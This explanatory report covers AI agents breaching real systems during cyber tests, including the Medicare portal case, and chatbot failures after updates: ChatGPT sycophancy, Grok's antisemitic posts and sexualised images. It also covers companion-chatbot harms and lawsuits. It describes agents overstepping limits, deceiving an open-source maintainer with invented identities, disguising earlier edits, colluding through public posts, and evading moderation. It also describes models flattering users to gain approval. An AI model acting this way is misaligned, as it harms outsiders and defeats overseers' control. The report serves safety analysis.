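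Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It has since promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and check its partners more strictly. It also paused some training and reorganised parts of its safety work, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

### The British tests with the internet switched on

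The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left its agents connected to the internet to see what they could do under the same conditions as human attackers. It also had the developers' cyber filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

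Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. These proportions are not reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

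In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on a person being careful.

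Part of the cause, as at OpenAI, was that the task seemed impossible. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not forbidden them to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, because it had not thought it needed to. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

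AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it will require a specific justification for internet access. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its models went beyond the intended boundaries in tests by other outside evaluators.

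### The Medicare portal

An agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending for OpenAI, not while taking a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament, dates the break-in to 19 June. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

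Press accounts differ on whether the agent was in training or under test. Business Today's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* attributes the phrase "training exercises" to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, but calls the same run an internal evaluation when giving OpenAI's explanation. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* also uses both terms. Information Age describes documents about an internal agent without the usual public safeguards, which OpenAI found while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

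The agent was therefore not a released product in a customer's hands, but it is still unclear whether it was being trained or evaluated. The difference matters because training changes a model and evaluation normally does not. If the agent was in training and received a reward for its answer, that reward may have made later break-ins more likely.

### Tests, releases and what lies between

The four cases had different causes, but in each of them the people running the agents learned of the problem afterwards.

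| Case | Did the organisation intend internet access? | How it learned of the problem | Time from first intrusion or unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | An alert about other activity, then contact with the victim | 9 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No | A review of old transcripts | Up to about 3 months |
| AISI's runs | Yes | General security monitoring | 3 days |
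| Medicare portal | Yes | A review of old runs | Up to about 8 weeks |

These incidents were partly failures of development that no control on release would have prevented. Pre-release safety reviews are for models that a company plans to release. OpenAI had no such plan for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a stricter release decision would not have affected it.

These agents ran without the safeguards that companies build into released products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running the models with Codex's instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Anthropic likewise says its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies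 are judging their own products in hindsight, but their claims are credible enough to raise the question of why the agents ran without these safeguards.

Evaluators have a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks hacking tasks, since they cannot measure a model's skill at tasks it is kept from attempting. But they can still measure that skill inside the sandbox while a monitor checks for attacks on outsiders, so the same reason does not justify turning off the monitor.

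A test with live internet access can also be seen as a deployment. The ExploitGym agents were not deployed in the usual sense, because no one was relying on their work, but this made no practical difference to Hugging Face or to the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive. Both faced a capable agent with fewer safeguards than the versions sold to customers. It therefore makes sense to hold such tests to deployment standards for containment, monitoring and notifying victims. They are a weaker basis for estimating how often products fail, because few customers disable the filters, set an impossible task and tell the model to hack something. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

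The Hugging Face attack also shows that evaluators cannot assume an agent has only the access they meant to give it. OpenAI believed its test was sealed. It would be safer to plan for whatever the agent could reach if one barrier failed.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies also use unreleased models internally. Employees may write real code with one, or a small group may use it only for experiments, as with OpenAI's research model. An internal model can still be more dangerous than a product. OpenAI let some of its ExploitGym agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and found that longer reasoning could make an agent more likely to join the message board.

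OpenAI took several days to shut down the research model. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work involving the model's family. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Even so, it found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

On 19 July, agents running on a second internal model regained administrator access to the shared server, using material that earlier agents had left behind. This model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but the two had different later training. OpenAI now says it will run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally.

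### Telling the people affected

Outsiders are unlikely to learn about internal failures unless the company tells them. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear for another nine days. Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

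In another case, researchers found OpenAI agents passing messages on a public German wiki. Fortune reports that when the moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters reported it. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said it had to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, evaluation and deployment.

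METR has called for independent investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether a developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic and AISI say they intend to have METR review their incidents. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. By December, the government was planning to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

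## Updates that failed after release at OpenAI and xAI

A chatbot that passed its launch tests can fail after a later update. The update may retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its replies. It may instead rewrite the system prompt or add a feature such as image editing. Each kind of update has led to a well-documented failure in OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok.

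Software companies have three standard protections against bad updates, all of which depend on someone having decided what counts as a problem. In a staged release, the company gives the update to a small share of users first and widens access only if no problems appear. A regression test repeats old checks after a change to confirm that what worked before still works. A rollback restores the previous version.

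### New weights: ChatGPT learns to flatter

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. For example, a sycophantic chatbot praises a bad business plan because the user seems to want praise, when it could politely tell him that the plan will lose money.

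Some of the replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about embracing hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with a line celebrating "the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

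The second of OpenAI's two postmortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the fullest account of the cause. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

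Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval makes up a share *w* of the total score, the two replies receive

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* passes one-third. If *w* starts at 20%, a change that adds ten percentage points leaves the honest reply ahead, 0.71 to 0.69. Two such changes bring *w* to 40% and put the flattering reply ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. A company that tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the postmortem includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

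OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.

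Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against a large set of favourable metrics, which Interconnects puts at hundreds of signals. It launched the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The mistake is understandable, since models often feel odd during development and most of these need at most a small adjustment. But the testers were the only people in the process whose job was to judge the replies as a whole.

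OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was reasonably quick, but every user already had the update by the time OpenAI recognised the fault.

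### A new system prompt: Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in 2025 also owned the social network X. Grok has an account there and replies in public to anyone who tags it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

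In a technical statement, xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, in code that runs before a request reaches the chatbot. The update left the model unchanged but added an outdated set of instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff then experimented with the wording and blamed three instructions: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says these instructions led Grok to match the other posts in a thread full of hate speech when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

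xAI says it normally tests a model alone and then tests the complete chatbot, including its prompt, against the kinds of people found on X. It does not explain in its statement why those tests did not prevent this failure. The tests may have included too few hostile threads, but it seems more likely that nobody ran them, because the change was in neighbouring code and may not have looked like a change to Grok.

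xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompt since May 2025, when it blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's repeated false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls. Publication is useful, but it couldn't have revealed this fault in advance. Outsiders could read the official prompt without knowing that other code was about to add to it.

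A deliberate change to Grok's instructions is another possible explanation. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's account a flimsy excuse and attributes the episode to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the chatbot. xAI's revised prompt kept the line about politically incorrect claims, with a requirement for empirical evidence. The deliberate edit and the appended instructions came too close together for timing alone to show which caused the behavior, and xAI published its conclusions without the experimental results. The appended instructions are a plausible trigger, but the deliberate edit may have made the behavior worse.

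System prompts are prone to this kind of mistake because they are so easy to change. A programmer told Fortune (2025) that an edit can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without retraining. This also makes mistakes easier to fix. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. They deleted the added instructions and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. xAI also says it introduced further monitoring and new pre-release checks.

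The instructions still had effects after xAI deleted them. A week later, the company reported that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the internet when someone asked for its surname and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts again to fix this (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### A new feature: editing photographs of real people

On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit images with Grok. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

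To estimate how many were sexualised, they analysed 525,000 of the images posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether those images were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 images and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were classified as sexualised, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made, which gave an estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children. Because that estimate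 rests on only 101 cases, its 95% range from sampling error alone is about 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling error matters much less for the three million figure, which depends mainly on what the classifier counted as sexualised.

CCDH's definition included realistic images of men and children as well as women in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. This breadth probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates, neither of which measures the number of victims. CCDH did not examine the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with images generated from text.

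A separate analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), supports the general scale. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the more than 20,000 images it examined. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks identified roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, far below the rate of about 190 a minute implied by CCDH's total. Copyleaks was looking for nonconsensual images in the stream it could observe, on the day the trend took off, so its figure is better read as a minimum.

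### The repairs that also failed

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X.

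These restrictions were also updates, and they failed. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the Grok platform.

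Part of the difficulty was that the January limits on X did not at first cover the separate Grok app and website. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says xAI restricted those too after discussions with Ofcom. Virginia alleges that users could still make nonconsensual images there. Both accounts may be accurate, because a filter can be switched on and still be easy to evade. Virginia's investigators say Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to get around them.

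### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Several other governments opened inquiries, but the main European ones had produced no findings by their latest updates.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January. In October, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom cannot investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images, because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots.

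The European Commission opened its own case in January. It is examining whether X controlled the risks and whether X should have sent a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The case was still undecided when she wrote on 3 December, the week an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

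French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider investigation that includes Grok's sexualised images and Holocaust denial. In May, the Paris prosecutor asked investigating judges to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, as Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer protection laws. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* quotes Virginia's complaint: "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." xAI, which SpaceX bought in February and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, says it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse.

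It is also defending a London lawsuit by Jess Asato, a member of parliament, over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. The company argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach her privacy and that it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If she can prove this, the company will find it harder to argue that the images were its users' work alone.

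The Commission's question about assessing risks before deployment may matter most for future updates. An inquiry that starts after release cannot prevent the first few million images, but if companies must assess new functions in advance, someone at least has to consider how people will use them.

### What could have caught each failure

| Update | Staged release | Regression test | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
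| GPT-4o's weights | A small trial took place, but its measures favoured the faulty model | A sycophancy test would probably have caught the change | Began four days after the first users got the update and took about 24 hours |
| Grok's system prompt | Would have limited the number of bad posts | Hostile threads, run through the complete chatbot, would probably have caught the change | Staff disabled Grok after about 16 hours and removed the instructions |
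| Grok's image editing | Would have shown some of the misuse, though perhaps not its scale | There was no earlier version to compare, but a basic misuse test would have worked | X kept the feature and restricted it in steps over 16 days |

A staged release would have helped most with the Grok prompt. The bad replies were public and obvious within hours, so showing the new version to 1% of users would have exposed the fault with far less harm. It would have helped less with the image feature, because much of the misuse spread as users copied each other and Musk, and a small trial before that trend began could have shown little misuse. It would have helped least with GPT-4o, where a longer trial using the same approval ratings might only have strengthened the case for launching.

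Unlike the rare failures that test sets miss, this one was easy to detect once the trend had started. If 41% of images are sexualised, a reviewer who looks at 20 chosen at random has less than a one in 30,000 chance of seeing no sexualised ones. xAI had shown in July 2025 that it could switch Grok off on X within a day. Its slow response in January therefore looks like a decision about what to tolerate, although the company disputes that.

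A regression test has to run on the complete product after every change that could affect it. Testing Grok's model alone would not have revealed the fault, because the model was sound. Such tests also need realistic material, such as the real conversations that OpenAI later replayed through an unreleased model. That method is a natural way to check an update, but it failed to predict the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4, a problem closely related to sycophancy.

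Rollbacks limit how long a fault lasts, but they do not undo what it has already produced. CCDH found that images were still available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. OpenAI also could not withdraw advice that people had already followed.

### Why approval is a poor measure of safety

Users press the thumbs-up button moments after reading a reply, before they know how its advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and regret following it a month later, but her positive rating remains. A confident wrong answer can also earn the same rating as a correct one if the user cannot tell them apart. Because ratings are averaged, an update still scores well if 99 people enjoy its warmer tone and it encourages one person in crisis to act on a delusion.

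Approval ratings also come only from users, so the women shown in Grok's images had no say in them. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and the figures do not show how much of the surge they caused, but a company that judged the feature by engagement alone would have called it a success. The faulty instructions of July 2025 had also included one to keep Grok's replies engaging.

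OpenAI said in its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is an improvement because the consequences of bad advice have time to appear. But a person who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for months. Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide have made this concern more serious.

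In its second postmortem, OpenAI went further, promising to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The promise to block launches is the most valuable because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. In a simple sycophancy test, an evaluator asks the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and checks whether the model agrees both times. If it does, at least one reply must be wrong, even though users might like both.

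## Chatbots used for companionship and emotional support

People who use chatbots for company may choose an app built for the purpose, such as Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, or they may confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT after months of using it for something else. The harm tends to build over weeks, and no single reply has to look alarming. A chatbot might tell a lonely teenager that it understands him, ask about his day and agree that his parents don't listen. A reviewer would probably approve any one of these replies, but getting them every evening for two months could leave him with nobody else to talk to.

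The failure is also hard for the user to notice. The shoe shop's customer learns that the chatbot invented a refund rule when a clerk refuses her refund. But a person in crisis may find a harmful reply comforting, and a child may not know what a better reply would look like.

### How the harm builds up

Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. A plausible reason is that a message about suicide stands out in a new chat but is only a small part of the input after several hundred messages in the tone of a close friendship, so another friendly reply fits the pattern better than a referral.

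Even if the safeguards held steady, heavy users would still receive some bad replies. If the safeguards failed in one reply out of 1,000, for example, someone who receives 300 replies a day would get about nine bad ones in a month.

The warning signs may also be spread across separate chats. A user might describe feeling hopeless on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this as a distinct problem, because the second chat looks harmless if the system has no access to the first.

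A chatbot that agrees with delusions can do harm without producing any forbidden content. Say a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him and asks whether a parked van could be part of it. If the chatbot calls his suspicion reasonable, he may return with more evidence, and each round of agreement makes the belief harder to give up. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 made such agreement more likely, but the tendency is not confined to that update. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in October 2026, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes another pending case, in which lawyers argue that ChatGPT worsened the mental health crisis of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025.

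Dependence can develop even when every reply is kind and accurate. A chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't get tired of its user and may remember what the user said last month. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a journalist could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him it loved him in 2023. A dependent user can also close the window but no longer wants to.

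Finally, some bots claim to be human or to be therapists. Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit is described below, alleged that Character.AI's bots presented themselves to her son as real people and as a licensed psychotherapist. Such claims give users a false reason to trust the bot's advice and put off finding a real therapist, and suggest protections that users don't have. In November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. That case concerns violence against others, but it shows that a company may deny having a therapist's duties even when users treat its chatbot as a therapist.

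### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

The family's law firm, Edelson PC, presents their case most fully in the *First Amended Complaint*. The family alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant within a few months. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he let others see, while it had seen everything and was "still your friend". The family also alleges that ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with him in January 2025. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. It also allegedly offered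 to draft a suicide note.

The family blames two changes to OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, which originally required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that requirement in May 2024 with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

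The timing suggests the rule change played a part, but a worsening crisis could also explain why he wrote more. There is also a case for the change, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment, and the new instructions still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The harder question for OpenAI is whether it tested how a model would follow those instructions over thousands of messages.

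The family also alleges that OpenAI's software detected the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the complaint's claim that the moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. If those figures are right, OpenAI's detector worked at least some of the time, but the company had no effective response to what it flagged. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert in June 2026 made a similar mistake with an agent.

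In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Carrier Management (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. OpenAI also argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of the product.

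Both sides are drawing on the same logs, and both descriptions could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous help on other occasions, so the number of referrals does not disprove the allegation. Quoting the worst replies does not establish what caused the death either. A court would need to see the replies in order, along with evidence about the rest of his life.

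No court has yet weighed that evidence. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a single judge could take over. The Raines had opposed this. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over the cases and approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That is an early procedural step, and no finding on causation had been reported by December 2026.

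### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, aged 14. She sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, that October. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. Google had hired the founders and agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company.

Garcia alleged that her son became emotionally dependent on a bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and withdrew from his family. She also claimed that the platform did not respond adequately when he began expressing thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to court documents, he was messaging the bot just before he died, and it encouraged him to "come home".

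The phrase "come home" shows why a filter that checks one message at a time can miss danger. The phrase is ordinary in a romance between fictional characters, but it could mean something else to a boy who had talked about dying, and a filter would need to check the earlier messages to detect that.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage she was deciding only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, not whether they were true.

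If the settlement holds, no trial will decide that. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that in January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", which still needed final terms and the court's approval. The defendants settled four other families' cases at the same time and did not disclose the terms. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI was bankrupt by October. The effect on the families depends on the undisclosed terms, particularly how much Google agreed to pay and whether the money had already been paid. As of December 2026, the case had produced a settlement and a useful early ruling, but no finding that a chatbot caused a death.

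On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are better read as one set of allegations than as eight separate investigations. The same week, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, also sued OpenAI. Their lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems. If they can prove that, OpenAI will find it harder to argue, as it has in the Raine case, that the user was already at risk before using the chatbot.

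### How many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT

Lawsuits show what may have happened to a few people. OpenAI has published one set of estimates for ChatGPT's wider user base, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI gave the estimates as percentages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people using the figure of roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

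| What the conversation indicates | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The numbers also depend heavily on the detector. OpenAI warns that for such rare conversations it must accept false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. For example, if 0.10% of users were truly at risk, and the detector found 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.15% of users. Nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms, and the detector would miss a fifth of the users at risk.

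Even a perfect detector would measure how many users need help, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will tell a chatbot. The 1.2 million includes people ChatGPT helped, people it made no difference to and people it may have harmed. OpenAI's estimates don't show how often the replies were bad or what would have happened to similar people who did not use the chatbot, and researchers would need both to estimate harm.

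OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October percentages still held, about 630,000 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But neither that update nor OpenAI's May post on context gave new percentages, and the old ones may be out of date.

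Williams and colleagues measured emotional reliance rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These rates are newer, and they are closer to a measure of failure because they count the chatbot's replies rather than users' distress, but they do not measure how many people became dependent.

### What experiments have found

Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest randomised trial of everyday chatbot use and loneliness, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

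The assigned conditions made only a modest difference. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

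That last result does not prove that chatbots make people lonely, although it is often taken that way. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT is better or worse than none. Its participants were adults, while the Raine and Garcia cases concern teenagers who used chatbots for months.

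Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. The paper's longest experiment lasted about a week, and dependence takes longer than that to develop.

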